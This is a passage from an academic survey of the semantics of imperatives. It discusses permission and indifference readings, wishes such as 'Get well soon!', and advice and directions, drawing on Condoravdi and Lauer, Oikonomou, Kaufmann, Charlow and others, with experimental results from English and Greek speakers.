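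The philosopher C. L. Hamblin, in 1987, and Schwager, in her 2006 dissertation, argued against treating these sentences as true conditionals. Not every *if*-clause states a condition. In J. L. Austin's example "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", the biscuits are there whether or not anyone wants them, and the *if*-clause indicates why the information might matter to the hearer. Similarly, "if you like" might only show that the host is making an offer rather than a demand.

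Condoravdi and Lauer reply that Hamblin's and Schwager's arguments assume that the imperative expresses a necessity based on rules or goals. On that assumption, an imperative used to offer a cookie would wrongly mean "If you want a cookie, you must take one." A guest who wanted a cookie but declined because she was on a diet would be failing to do something she had to do. If the imperative expresses a conditional preference, she can decline without breaking any rule.

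The reply removes the obligation, but it still seems to imply that the host prefers the dieting guest to eat the cookie. Condoravdi and Lauer could avoid this by taking "want" to mean what the guest wants all things considered. If she has decided against the cookie, the condition is not met, and the host does not have that preference. On this reading, I see no objection to their conditional in these examples, but the examples don't show that it is the right analysis.

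The answer depends on how strong the imperative is. If the host's sentence means "I prefer that you have a cookie", the preference can sensibly depend on what the guest wants. If it means "You may have a cookie", the guest presumably has permission either way, and "if you like" is more like Austin's *if*-clause.

### One imperative over a list

Indifference is harder to explain as an expression of preference, since nobody can have effective preferences for both turning left and turning right at the same junction. Condoravdi and colleagues propose that the two sentences can share a single silent imperative element, IMP, which applies to a list of contents:

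IMP([p, q])

Here p is the driver's going right and q is the driver's going left. People can mean a list as "all of these" or as "one of these". A cook who says "I need beans, corn, tomatoes" for a dish needs all of them, but someone who says "I need water, tea, coffee" and adds that any liquid would work needs only one. Because the driver can't go both ways, only the second reading makes sense:

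IMP(p ∨ q)

The passenger endorses the driver's going right or left, but neither direction by itself. In "Call your mom! Don't call your mom! I don't care!", the two options cover every possibility, so the speaker endorses something that is certain to happen. This can still be worth saying if both options are under discussion, because it shows that the speaker favours neither. The same analysis covers "Go right! Go left! You'll get there either way", where the speaker gives useful advice.

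Ordinary statements provide some independent support for the list analysis. A speaker can say "He betrayed us. He didn't betray us. Who knows." without contradiction, and nobody concludes from this that statements don't commit speakers to their truth. The analysis also fits von Fintel and Iatridou's observation that "Go left and go right! I don't care" sounds incoherent, because "and" rules out the "one of these" reading.

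Imperatives with an explicit "or" are harder to explain. On this analysis, "Leave or stay overnight! It's up to you" and "Leave! Stay overnight! I don't care" both have the content that the addressee leaves or stays, yet the first gives the addressee a choice and the second expresses indifference. Condoravdi and colleagues sketch an explanation in which "or" adds that the speaker's preference depends on the addressee's.

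Incomplete lists are a further difficulty. In one of Oikonomou's examples, an indifferent speaker says "Sign this paper" and continues with "burn this paper, eat this paper". The speaker presumably would not mind if the addressee put the paper in a drawer instead. But if the speaker endorses only the listed options, doing so goes against the speaker's preference. Condoravdi and colleagues could perhaps treat the list as unfinished, but they would then need to explain what the speaker endorses.

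### The list intonation experiment

If indifference depends on hearing a list, intonation that suggests a list should make the indifference easier to hear. Condoravdi and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 280 native speakers of American English recruited online. Four people recorded 12 imperatives, including "Open the window!" and "Have a cookie!", each in two versions. The pitch fell at the end of one version, while in the other it rose and then stayed high, as it often does in an unfinished list.

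Each participant heard six of the imperatives, three with each intonation. After each one, the participant chose the more likely of two written continuations. For "Turn left!", these were:

- "Don't go straight. There's heavy traffic there." (endorsement)
- "Don't turn left! You'll get there either way." (indifference)

The odds of participants choosing the indifference continuation were about four times as high after list intonation as after falling intonation (β = 1.39 in log-odds, standard error 0.15, p < 0.001), but endorsement was the more common choice with both. Condoravdi and colleagues conclude that the intonation signals a list but leaves open whether the list means "all of these" or "one of these". Some participants also chose indifference after falling intonation, so list intonation makes this reading more likely but is not required for it.

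The result supports a connection between lists and indifference. Participants' expectation that the speaker will go on does not fully explain it, because both continuations begin with another imperative. Von Fintel and Iatridou propose that hearers assume the strongest endorsement the context allows, but this principle alone does not predict the connection.

The result does not show that two imperatives share one silent element, because list intonation might also make a speaker sound less invested in what the addressee does. That would fit a theory in which endorsement varies. Condoravdi and colleagues deny that list intonation weakens endorsement, but they did not ask participants how much the speaker seemed to want the act. The general preference for endorsement does not decide between the theories either, since it could come from the imperative's meaning or from a default assumption about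 speakers.

### Evidence for a hidden "may"

Oikonomou takes the weak uses as basic and derives orders from them. Part of her evidence comes from the word "only". In an example from Haida and Repp (2012), one person tells another "Only paint the round table". This means the painter doesn't have to paint the other tables if he has just complained of being tired, but that he must not paint them if he has just offered to paint them all.

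In Greek, the phrase "only the round table" can come after the verb or at the front of the sentence. When the phrase is at the front, "only" applies to the whole sentence, including any modal verb. This makes it possible to compare imperatives with "can" and "need":

| Greek sentence beginning "Only the round table" | What it conveys about the other tables |
|---|---|
| "… you can paint" | The painter may not paint them |
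| "… you need to paint" | The painter does not have to paint them |
| "… paint" (imperative) | The painter may not paint them |

The imperative behaves like a sentence with "can". If it contained a hidden "must", the sentence should mean that the other tables are optional. If it contained no modal, it would be hard to explain why moving the phrase has the same effect as it does with "can".

Speakers' judgments are less clear-cut. Oikonomou asked 27 Greek speakers to rate the naturalness of sentences from 0 to 100. Imperatives with "only" at the front averaged 82 in contexts that called for a prohibition and 57 in contexts that called for leniency. The difference is in the direction she predicts, but a score of 57 is weak evidence that speakers reject the lenient reading. One lenient sentence containing "at least" scored 44 when "only" was at the front and 87 when it followed the verb. She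 describes the study as a small pilot and advises caution. Her Hungarian and Serbian consultants reported the Greek pattern, but her two Bulgarian consultants did not find it in imperatives.

The Greek equivalent of "even" gives similar results. In an unimportant local election, a supporter of the left can tell someone "Vote even for Nea Dimokratia", a right-wing party. "Even" implies that the same is true of at least one other party. This makes sense with permission, because a voter may be allowed to choose any of several parties, but not with a requirement, because each voter can choose only one. The sentence works with the Greek word for "can" but not with "must", "should" or "I want you to".

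Greek imperatives do not always mean "may", however. With *oposdipote* ("definitely") inside the clause, "Go to the party" becomes a requirement, and a sentence beginning "Only this book" then means that other books are optional. Oikonomou concludes that the imperative has no fixed strength. It restricts attention to futures that satisfy the speaker's desires about what the addressee does, and *oposdipote* specifies that the act happens in all of them. Without such a word, the meaning of "Open the window" is by default:

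∃w′ (the speaker's desires are satisfied in w′ ∧ the addressee opens the window in w′)

In words, there is at least one future that satisfies the speaker's desires and in which the addressee opens the window. To turn this into an order, hearers rule out the alternative:

¬∃w′ (the speaker's desires are satisfied in w′ ∧ the addressee does not open the window in w′)

The window is now opened in every future that satisfies the speaker's desires, so the addressee has to open it. "You can open the door" does not become an order in this way, because a speaker who meant "must" could have said "must". On Oikonomou's account, the imperative has no stronger alternative. The reading also depends on stress. In Greek, main stress on "open" favours permission, while main stress on "window" allows an order.

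If Oikonomou is right, a speaker need not prefer the act, but the act must be compatible with the speaker's desires. This explains why "Sure, open it" is natural and why the speaker can't add "I don't want you to". It also allows "Go right! Go left!", since both directions can be compatible with what the passenger wants. Concessions fit less well, because if the father still wants his daughter at home, no future in which she leaves satisfies all his desires. Oikonomou would have to count only the desires that still guide his actions, which would bring her account close to Condoravdi and Lauer's distinction.

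The linguist Naomi Francis found evidence that English imperatives contain a hidden "may". In an example from *Imperatives as weak modals*, a professor supervising an exam orders students to stop writing by saying "Put down your pens. Close your exam papers even!" This sounds odd, but the same words are fine if the professor is telling students that the exam no longer matters and they can do as they like. "You even have to close your exam papers" is also fine, so "even" is compatible with requirements in general. The order sounds odd because "even" implies that an alternative also holds, while the step that strengthens "may" into an order excludes alternatives.

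Francis makes a similar argument about "any" in *Licensing free choice any on an existential semantics for imperatives*. "You may read any book" is natural, but "You must read any book" is odd. Yet she points out that "Read any book!" is a good reply to "How do I get into your book club?", where it means that the questioner has to read a book but can choose which one. She proposes that "any" depends on the hidden "may", and that the meaning is strengthened into a requirement afterwards.

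### Do orders and permissions differ in meaning?

Sam Carter uses "any" to argue for a different conclusion in *Force and Choice*. On what he calls the dominant view, directive uses impose obligations and permissive uses extend permissions, but the two have the same semantic content. On this view, "Take my seat" has the same content whether a passenger says it on a crowded subway or a pilot says it to her co-pilot. Carter attributes the view to Portner, Kaufmann, Condoravdi and Lauer, and Starr, among others.

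He first gives several tests for telling the uses apart. "By all means" goes with "Do what you like" but not with "Do what I say". A speaker can say "Do what I say, and do it now", but would more naturally follow "Do what you like" with "but do it now". These tests show that the distinction is real, but not whether it belongs to force or content.

The main argument compares "any" with "every". As an order, "Eat anything on your plate" means the same as "Eat everything on your plate", so the speaker can't coherently add "but you may leave some food on it". As a permission, "Eat anything in the fridge" doesn't mean "Eat everything in the fridge", and the speaker can add "but you must leave some food in it". "Must" and "may" differ in the same way. If you must eat each item, you must eat all of them, but if you may eat each item, it doesn't follow that you may eat them all. Carter argues that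 both main theories of "any" therefore require the two kinds of imperative to differ in meaning. He proposes two silent markers, one for directives and one for permissives. The permissive marker only establishes that the act is not prohibited, so the speaker doesn't have to favour it.

Carter and Francis disagree about examples like "Press any key". Francis thinks such sentences can be orders that leave a choice. Carter treats "Press any key" as a permission relative to a goal, such as continuing with a computer program, and notes that the instructions can also offer a different option, such as clicking a button. The book club example fits Carter's account, because the questioner has a goal. The account is harder to apply to another of Francis's examples, in which someone asks "What are your orders?" and is told "Read any book."

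If imperatives could contain either a silent "must" or a silent "may", Greek imperatives beginning "Only the round table" should be ambiguous. Oikonomou takes the absence of the lenient reading as evidence against this ambiguity. But some speakers in her pilot seem to accept that reading, so the data do not yet rule out two meanings.

Hungarian speakers can mark permission with *nyugodtan*, literally "calmly". Halm, in *Free Choice Items and Imperatives in Hungarian*, observes that a speaker can say "Stop" without preparation, but can add *nyugodtan* only if both people know that the addressee is already considering stopping, for example because he looks tired. Halm proposes that permissions concern a list of actions under consideration, separate from the addressee's to-do list. He also argues that "Take any dress", used as a permission, gives the addressee no definite task to put on a to-do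 list.

This supports the idea that permission responds to what the addressee has in mind. However, the restriction may come from *nyugodtan* rather than the imperative. Oikonomou reports that plain Hungarian imperatives can give permission too, so it would help to know whether they have the same restriction. English offers don't seem to have it, since a host can say "Have a cookie" to a guest who has not been thinking about food.

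### What would decide the matter

Cases where the speaker has no preference would be a more useful test of the main theories than cases where the speaker opposes the act, which do not separate the theories because most now rule out "Open it, but I don't want you to". Suppose someone says "Sure, open it" about a window and then watches the other person struggle with a stuck catch that the speaker could easily release. On Condoravdi and Lauer's account, the speaker is committed to acting as though they preferred the window open, so doing nothing is hard to reconcile with what they said. If the imperative only requires that the speaker not object, doing nothing is unhelpful but consistent with what they said.

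A similar test would work for indifference. A passenger says "Go right! Go left! I don't care" at a junction where the driver could also go straight on. If the passenger endorses only the listed options, listeners should expect the passenger to object to going straight. If each imperative means only that the passenger can accept that direction, the words don't show how the passenger feels about going straight. Listeners should hear the full sequence in two versions, one with falling intonation and one with list intonation, and say how the passenger would react if the driver went straight.

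Researchers would need a larger Greek study that controls stress and compares individual speakers' answers to decide between a hidden "may" and two separate meanings. If most speakers reject the lenient reading when "Only the round table" comes first in the sentence, that would favour the hidden "may". If they accept it easily with the right stress, two meanings would become more plausible, although Oikonomou would first have to show that her strengthening step could not produce the same reading.

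## Good wishes and curses: must anyone be able to act

A daughter whose father permits her to take the train can choose to take it, but a patient who reads "Get well soon!" on a card can't simply choose to get well. Permissions raise the question of whether the speaker must favour the act, and wishes raise the further question of whether there has to be an act at all, or anyone able to perform it.

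### Who hears the wish

Condoravdi and Lauer distinguish four kinds of wish, which differ in who hears them. The addressee hears or reads the good wish "Get well soon!" and the curse "Drop dead!" The speaker of "Be blond!" addresses a blind date who is absent, and "Please, don't rain!" has no addressee.

Wishes to absent people or to things often concern facts that are already settled. Roberts uses an example from the short story "The Lady or the Tiger", in which a captive must open one of two doors, knowing that a beautiful lady is behind one and a tiger behind the other. Before opening a door, he thinks "Be the lady!" In another of her examples, a woman who is unexpectedly taking a friend home for coffee can't remember what state she left the house in, and thinks "Please don't be a mess!"

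Jary and Kissine take a more extreme case from Marc Dominicy and Nathalie Franken. An archaeologist whose theory depends on the age of a mummy says "Please, be born before 4000 BC!" as she is about to unwrap it. The date of birth was settled thousands of years ago, but she can sensibly say this until she has dated the mummy. The outcome of a wish therefore has to be open only as far as the speaker knows.

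In 1990, Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed that every imperative, whatever its force, has agentive content, meaning that it concerns something the addressee does or sees to. Condoravdi and Lauer reject this because imperatives can express wishes. In their view, the addressee is responsible for the outcome only if there is an addressee who can influence it, so the responsibility comes from the situation, not the content.

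### The no-control condition

According to Condoravdi and Lauer, an imperative can express a mere wish only if the people involved take it for granted that the addressee, if there is one, can do nothing to bring the content about. They test this with a sentence that combines two imperatives:

"Have a good trip and get a lot of work done on the train!"

The first half is a good wish. The second half sounds like urging because the traveller can decide whether to work, even though the hearer might expect another wish after the first. Condoravdi and Lauer allow for an exception if something outside his control determines whether he can work. For example, if he needs to find a seat to be able to work, the second half could be a wish too.

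"Have a nice journey back" is normally a wish, but Jary and Kissine imagine a strained context in which a nice journey depends on the addressee, because he has to avoid bothering his fellow passengers. The sentence can then be a request, but no longer a good wish.

Kaufmann gives a German example that fits this pattern. German speakers hardly ever accept passive imperatives, but they can say "Werd von einem Haifisch gebissen!" (roughly "Get bitten by a shark!") as a curse. Adding the particle *mal* can turn it into a dare. Without *mal*, it can only be a curse, presumably because a shark bite happens to a person rather than being something the person does.

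However, the addressee can have some influence over whether a wish comes true. A patient told "Get well soon" can rest and take medicine, and someone told "Enjoy the show" can switch off their phone, yet both sentences are still wishes. A more accurate condition is that the participants treat the outcome as not being up to the addressee. This condition is harder to test, because we need a way to tell how people treat the outcome without relying on whether the sentence sounds like a wish.

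### Why control should matter

Condoravdi and Lauer's theory explains the condition without a separate rule for wishes. A speaker who prefers something that only the addressee can bring about must also want him to decide to do it, so the traveller hears the second half of the test sentence as urging. A good trip depends mostly on delays, the weather and other passengers, so the speaker has no decision to encourage, and the preference that remains conveys a wish.

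The account explains why some imperatives can't be wishes, but it also allows at least one wish, "Win the lottery!", that English speakers apparently don't use.

On the hidden-modal view, "Get well soon!" means roughly that the addressee gets well in all the futures that best fit the speaker's wishes. Condoravdi and Lauer object that if speakers can use their own wishes as the standard, they should be able to express any wish with an imperative, including a mere wish that a traveller get some work done.

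This objection is too strong as it stands, because Kaufmann treats the wish reading as a fallback for contexts where the imperative would not settle any salient decision. The traveller can decide whether to work, so the second imperative in the test sentence can settle that decision and sound like urging.

The word "salient" creates a difficulty. A traveller who has never thought about working on the train has no salient decision to make about it, so the rule seems to allow the sentence as a mere wish. But the sentence still sounds like urging. Kaufmann could reply that the sentence itself makes the decision salient. She would then need to explain why "Enjoy the show" doesn't also make the theatregoer's decision about his phone salient.

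Roberts raises a different objection, about truth. "That's true" is an odd reply to an imperative, and Kaufmann explains this partly by treating imperatives as performative, like a lecturer's "must" when it sets a deadline. Roberts points out that wishes don't seem to be performative. "Get well soon!" doesn't set a requirement or settle a decision, but "That's true" is as odd a reply to it as to an order. Kaufmann can say that speakers are authorities on their own wishes. But that also holds for someone who says "I want you to get well", and a suspicious patient can still reply "That's not true".

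Wishes pose a more basic problem for Portner's theory, in which an imperative adds to the addressee's to-do list. The weather has no such list, and Roberts observes that wishes involve no practical action that could go on one. A defender of the theory could plausibly say that people who plead "Please, don't rain!" are pretending that the weather can follow instructions, and perhaps that "Be blond!" involves a similar pretence. Pretence is not a plausible explanation of "Get well soon!", because the patient does have a to-do list and the sender isn't pretending that getting well is a task.

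### Wishes from a form made for directing

Jary and Kissine hold that imperatives are specially suited to producing action representations, the mental representations that can set off movement. Their paper on mood distinguishes two ways of understanding an utterance. People *consume* an utterance if they form the kind of representation its grammar is designed for, and the same state of affairs would satisfy both the representation and the utterance. Anyone who hears "Mary closed the door" can consume it by believing it. Only John can consume "Open the door, John", because only his intention to open the door is satisfied by the same event as the imperative. A bystander can understand the utterance in the second way, by forming a belief about what the speaker is telling John to do.

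The distinction explains why hearers look for an action in "Be the best in the class" but not in "Please don't rain". The plea could only be addressed to the sky or the clouds, and the speaker doesn't expect them to interpret it. Since nobody is meant to interpret the sentence, it doesn't have to describe an action. The same is true of the child who mutters "Please be out" and the archaeologist with the mummy. Jary and Kissine extend the explanation to advertisements such as "Be the envy of all your friends", which don't specify an addressee.

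"Get well soon" is harder to explain because it has an addressee whom the speaker expects to understand it. Jary and Kissine acknowledge good wishes as the only possible counterexample they know of. They treat such wishes as a peripheral use that needs its own explanation, and they suggest one in their paper on terminology. Good wishes and directives both need content that is still open as far as the speaker knows, so an imperative suits a good wish if the requirement of an action can be dropped. They conjecture that languages differ in how strict this requirement is.

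They don't accept Chung-hye Han's simpler explanation, proposed in 2000, that good wishes are indirect orders. If someone asks "Can you remember Mary's phone number?" as an indirect request, the hearer can answer "Yes, I can" and then give the number, responding to both the question and the request. But "Have a nice journey back" can't be interpreted as both a directive and a good wish at once. Kaufmann's test, based on how people report speech acts, gives the same result.

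The two theories therefore have trouble explaining different wishes. Condoravdi and Lauer explain "Get well soon" and "Please, don't rain" in the same way, but have trouble with "Win the lottery". Jary and Kissine can easily explain "Please, don't rain" and the oddness of "Win the lottery", but have to make an exception for "Get well soon".

### Which languages allow wishes

Languages differ in how freely speakers can use imperatives for good wishes. The table combines Jary and Kissine's examples, mostly from grammars, with the claim about Greek. An *optative* is a verb form for wishes, and *irrealis* forms describe things that are not, or not yet, real.

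| Language | Form for good wishes to the addressee |
|---|---|
| English, French | Imperative, but only for some wishes |
| Spanish | Imperative for some wishes; the subjunctive is much more productive |
| Georgian | Imperative, although an optative exists for third-person wishes |
| Javanese | Irrealis verb forms, not the imperative |
| Greek | Subjunctive, not the imperative |

Condoravdi and Lauer make the Greek claim in a footnote, and Kaufmann repeats it, citing Oikonomou's *Covert modals in root contexts* (2016). In *Temporal interpretation in directive speech acts* (2025), Oikonomou, Tsakali and colleagues say that Greek speakers can use either the imperative or the subjunctive for commands, requests, advice and permission, but only the subjunctive for wishes. They give the example "Na ta perasis omorfa!" ("Have fun!"), in which *na* marks the subjunctive.

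The example is a good wish to a listener, so it doesn't show whether Greek speakers can address an imperative to someone absent, as in "Be blond!" "Please, don't rain!" wouldn't show this either, because Greek speakers replace the imperative with a subjunctive form in negative sentences. A better test would be a wish without negation about something nobody present can affect.

### Part of the meaning or separate idioms?

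Condoravdi and Lauer take this variation as support for the view that imperative wishes derive from the meaning of the imperative form. Jary and Kissine, by contrast, take it as a sign that good wishes are peripheral, and think that the English ones have partly become idioms. This would explain why people say "Have a nice journey back", "Enjoy the show" and "Get well soon" but not "Win the lottery".

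The idiom explanation works best for wishes that people say to each other. English speakers immediately understand "Be the lady!" and "Please, be born before 4000 BC!", though nobody learned either as a fixed phrase. "Win the lottery" also seems more natural when the addressee is absent. A man who knows that his sister has bought a ticket could mutter "Please win the lottery!" while watching the draw at home, but "Win the lottery!" would be odd on her birthday card. If this judgment is right, English speakers can freely form imperative wishes when nobody is there to act on them, but use more conventional patterns when they wish someone well in person. Even these patterns are flexible, since "Have a nice …" can be completed in many ways.

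Greek is a problem for the view that a speaker's desire is enough to let an imperative express a wish. Greek speakers apparently don't use the imperative for wishes, even though its meaning seems well suited to them. According to Oikonomou, it restricts attention to futures that satisfy the speaker's desires. She also thinks that the subjunctive in main clauses involves the speaker's desires, so desire can't be what distinguishes the two forms.

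Competition between forms might explain the difference. Oikonomou, Tsakali and colleagues found that the Greek imperative and subjunctive compete in directives. They asked 84 participants to rate how natural both forms were in the same context, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). When the act was to happen immediately, the imperative averaged 4.73 and the subjunctive 2.93. When it was to happen later, the subjunctive averaged 4.43 and the imperative 3.28.

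Good wishes usually concern what happens later, which might favour the subjunctive. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because participants still found imperatives about later acts fairly natural. The study included nine pairs of imperatives and subjunctives expressing wishes, but only as fillers alongside the sentences it was designed to test.

Competition between forms would also fit some of the other languages. Spanish speakers use the second-person subjunctive for wishes much more freely than the imperative. The Georgian optative is specialised for third-person wishes, which leaves second-person wishes to the imperative. If this explanation is right, variation between languages is weak evidence about what imperatives mean, because a form can be suitable for wishes even when speakers prefer another. But the pattern comes from only a few languages, and confirming it would require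 a much larger comparison.

### Wishes that conflict

Incompatible wishes provide evidence from within English. A speaker who pleads for rain and then for a dry day seems to be wavering, while someone who says they want both is only describing mixed feelings. Condoravdi and Lauer explain this difference by proposing that effective preferences, unlike desires, have to be compatible.

Incompatible wishes clash in the same way as incompatible orders, so wishes and orders seem to share part of their meaning. That would be surprising if wishes were separate idioms that only expressed a desire.

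An idiom could still produce this effect if its meaning were closer to hoping than to wanting. "I hope it rains tomorrow, and I hope it stays dry" sounds nearly as unsettled as the two pleas, though neither half is an imperative. The conflict therefore shows that an imperative wish does more than express one desire among many, but it doesn't show that the extra element comes from the meaning imperatives have in orders.

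## Advice, directions and recipes: whose goal counts

Advice, directions and recipes are useful because of something the addressee wants or might want. The sender of a "Get well soon!" card, by contrast, wants the patient to recover, though the patient can't do so at will. A stranger who tells a traveller "Take the train" is suggesting something the traveller can easily do, but the stranger may not care whether he does it. A theory of the imperative therefore has to explain how the traveller's goal can account for the stranger's use of the imperative.

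### Counsel and command

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), complained that people confuse commands with counsel, his word for advice, because speakers use the imperative for both. Most people can tell them apart when they know who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. But readers who find "Do this" in a text often ignore the circumstances and choose whichever interpretation suits their argument.

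Hobbes distinguishes command from counsel by the reason for acting. Someone who commands gives no reason except his own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons based on the hearer's benefit. A command can therefore oblige a person who has agreed to obey, but counsel can't, because a person who ignores it harms only himself. If he promises to follow the counsel, it becomes a command.

His examples come from the Bible. "Honour thy parents" is a command because the reason to obey is God's will. "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poor" is counsel because those who do so will have treasure in heaven. But Jesus gives a command when he tells his disciples to go to a village, untie an ass and bring it to him, because their only reason to go is that their master wants it.

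Hobbes also claims that people who command seek their own benefit, because he thinks everyone aims at some good for himself. This part of the distinction is less convincing. A mother who orders her son to put on his coat may be thinking only of his health. She is still commanding him, because she expects him to obey whether or not he sees the benefit.

Tone, like grammar, is not a reliable way to tell commands from advice. Hobbes notes that a father or an army leader may soften a command by phrasing it as counsel, and he suspects people who press their advice too hard of serving themselves. For him, a counsellor professes to seek the hearer's good, whatever he really intends, so a stranger who cares nothing for a traveller can still give him counsel.

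In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle held that advising is not a kind of requesting, because an adviser is not trying, in the way a requester is, to get the hearer to act. He thought advising was more like telling people what is best for them. But in 1975 he listed *advise* among the verbs for directives.

Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, offers a way to reconcile these positions for moral advice. Kim counts advice as a directive but separates *speaker-first* directives, such as commands, from *hearer-first* ones. A moral adviser aims to guide hearers for their sake and morality's, and invites them to think about the reasons instead of demanding compliance. If so, a hearer who considers the advice and rejects it has still responded as the adviser invited. Street directions fit less well, since the stranger giving them may not be acting for the traveller's sake, and the traveller wants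 a route rather than a reason to reflect.

### Adopting a goal at the lowest rank

Condoravdi and Lauer hold that every imperative commits its speaker to an effective preference, one that guides action. They therefore have to find such a preference in a stranger who doesn't care where the traveller goes. They propose that people who don't care whether something happens, but know that someone else wants it, act as though they want it too. More exactly, a person is *cooperative by default* if he adds any goal *g* of another person that is relevant to the conversation to his own effective preferences, under this condition:

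for no p ∈ P: p < g

P is the set of the stranger's preferences, and p < g means that *g* ranks above *p*. The adopted goal therefore outranks none of them. It can still be a preference that nothing else outranks, which is what an imperative expresses, because the ranking is partial. Two preferences may be unranked relative to each other. If none of the stranger's preferences conflicts with the traveller's reaching San Francisco, none has to rank above that goal, and the goal can then guide what he does.

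If one of the stranger's own preferences conflicts with the goal he has adopted, consistency requires one to rank above the other. The adopted goal can't rank higher, so it has no effect. The stranger therefore doesn't have to drive the traveller to San Francisco, because he would rather not go there without a reason of his own.

The stranger's "Take the train" then works as follows:

1. The traveller's question makes his goal of reaching San Francisco relevant to the conversation.
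2. The stranger adopts this goal at the lowest rank.
3. He knows that the train goes there, so he also prefers that the traveller take it.
4. By uttering the imperative, he publicly commits himself to this preference.
5. The traveller looks for a reason why a stranger would have such a preference, and infers that the train goes to San Francisco.

The last step explains how someone can convey information with a sentence that expresses only a preference.

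Condoravdi and Lauer test the proposal with a speaker who answers "Take the train" and then adds that the journey is too dangerous, "so I don't want you to take it". They judge this reply odd. A speaker with that objection would prefer the traveller to go some other way, so taking the train could not be an effective preference. If there were no other way, the speaker would not have adopted the traveller's goal.

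Condoravdi and Lauer find "I wish you would not" equally odd after disinterested advice, though it is fine after reluctant permission, because a disinterested adviser has no remaining desire against the action. But this contrast depends on knowing that the adviser is disinterested. A woman who lives near a quiet beach might tell a tourist, "Take the path on the left. I wish you wouldn't, it's crowded enough already." This sounds rude but not incoherent. Condoravdi and Lauer can classify it as reluctant advice, which they allow for, but the imperative is the same one a disinterested neighbour would use.

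Kaufmann and Kaufmann point out that "Take the bus" is a good answer to "How do I get to New York?", but "I want you to take the bus" is not. To explain this, Condoravdi and Lauer have to assume that speakers can't use "want" to report a preference they have merely adopted. In that case, "I don't want you to" can't deny an adopted preference either, so it must report a real objection.

The test then fits Kaufmann's theory just as well, since her theory ranks the options by the traveller's goal and lets the stranger be neutral but not opposed. The theories differ more over "Take the train. It makes no difference to me whether you do", which sounds natural. Kaufmann can read the second sentence literally, while Condoravdi and Lauer have to say that it describes the stranger's preferences apart from the one he has just adopted. That is consistent with their proposal, but Kaufmann's explanation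 is simpler because it attributes the goal only to the traveller.

### Advice that takes the goal for granted

A conditional imperative such as "If you want to do semantics, study logic" names the addressee's goal explicitly. The speaker can't use it as a reason for or against doing semantics, and Kaufmann and Kaufmann explain this by the decision the addressee faces. They model the decision as a set of options that divides up the open possibilities. To address it, an imperative has to meet two conditions:

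- *Realism*: its content is compatible with at least one option.
- *Informativity*: its content rules out at least one option.

Suppose a man asks a friend for a good way to spend some money, and the friend replies, "If you want to host the dinner, buy a bigger dining table." The *if*-clause restricts attention to cases where he wants to host. In those cases, he could still buy a table, go on holiday or save the money, so the friend can use the imperative to recommend one option over the others.

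Now suppose he is deciding whether to host the dinner. The *if*-clause removes every possibility in which he doesn't host it, so only one option remains. Nothing the friend adds can be both realistic and informative about that decision, because ruling out the last option would leave none. So neither "So don't even think about hosting it" nor "So yeah, do host it" can follow. Either can follow "you have to buy a bigger dining table", which can just describe what hosting would involve.

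Kaufmann and Kaufmann also observe that the friend can say "If you want to host the dinner, buy a bigger dining table. But I would advise against it." Replacing "but" with "so" would present the second sentence as a conclusion from the first, while with "but" the friend can move to a different question. A conflict of preferences doesn't obviously explain this difference, since the friend is against the dinner in both versions.

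The addressee may never even have thought about the decision. Kaufmann and Kaufmann give the example of telling a visitor not to get into one of the illegal taxis outside the airport if she ever arrives there. She may not know that the taxis exist, and she may never fly in. The decision only has to arise if we suppose that she flies in.

Condoravdi and Lauer also analyze conditional imperatives in terms of conditional preferences. In the 2017 version, a speaker in commitment state *C* prefers *q* conditionally on *p* if adding *p* to *C* produces a state that includes a preference for *q*. Kaufmann and Kaufmann object that the theory only constrains what happens to the speaker's beliefs, where the speaker keeps the old ones and adds *p*, and doesn't define what happens to the preferences. This is a serious gap for advice, since an adviser often recommends something only on the supposition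 that the addressee has a certain goal.

### Directions for someone who isn't going

Charlow imagines a person who asks "How does one get to Union Square from here?" out of curiosity, and someone who answers "Take Broadway to 14th", knowing that she has no plans to go. This is a problem for Portner's theory, in which an imperative proposes an addition to the addressee's to-do list. The speaker only wants to tell her a route and isn't proposing that she do anything. Charlow thinks the imperatives in recipes, assembly manuals and user guides typically work this way too. They explain how to achieve an end, and readers who have that end may decide to follow them.

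Portner questioned whether "Take Broadway to 14th", given as an answer to someone asking for directions, is really an imperative, since it could be short for "You take Broadway to 14th". Charlow replies that this explanation fails for the verb "be". If someone asks how to get a woman's attention, a friend can say "Be cool as a cucumber", which can't be short for "You are cool as a cucumber" because dropping "you" would leave "are", not "be".

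A defender of the to-do list account might say that the speaker adds the route to a special list for the goal of getting to Union Square, whether or not anyone in the conversation has that goal. Portner similarly took "The Pope must relax his stance on contraception" to concern a goal such as protecting women's health in poorer countries, because someone who says this is not normally imposing an obligation on the Pope.

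Charlow rejects this reply because of how people respond to instructions:

| Utterance | "Actually, that's wrong" | "Sure, okay" |
|---|---|---|
| "Take Broadway to 14th", as an answer to "How does one get to Union Square?" | Natural | Odd |
| "Talk to your advisor more often", said to a student who wants to make progress | Not among his examples | Natural |

Portner's theory puts instructions and advice in the same part of the list, so it doesn't explain why "Sure, okay" should suit only the advice.

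On Charlow's account, the meaning of an imperative is a function that takes a set of preferences and returns the proposition that they require the imperative's content. Speakers normally use an imperative to propose that some set of preferences should come to require that content. When the conversation has already supplied a goal, such as getting to Union Square, the function can take that goal as its input. "Take Broadway to 14th" then expresses the proposition that getting to Union Square requires taking Broadway to 14th, and the speaker asserts that proposition. The speaker isn't asserting that the addressee will take Broadway, so this use doesn't break the rule that speakers can't use an imperative to assert its content.

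Several routes usually lead to the same place, so "requires" may seem too strong. Charlow suggests that the question may also involve secondary goals, such as a short and safe journey. The answer is then closer to "you ought to take Broadway" than to "you have to".

The evidence from replies is open to dispute. Roberts finds "That's false!" odd after "Take the A-train" when someone has asked how to get to Harlem. She finds "No, take the number 37 bus" natural, but treats it as correcting the proposed answer, not as denying that something is true. Both sets of judgments could be right, because "wrong" can describe things other than statements, such as a phone number or an exit. So the reply "that's wrong" shows that directions can be mistaken, but not that the person who gave them made an assertion.

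One of Charlow's own examples is also difficult for his account. He finds it odd to answer a question about the route with "Take Broadway to 14th, although I know that you won't." If the speaker were only asserting what the goal requires, adding the second half should not make the answer odd. The explicit statement "To get there you have to take Broadway, although I know that you won't" sounds much better.

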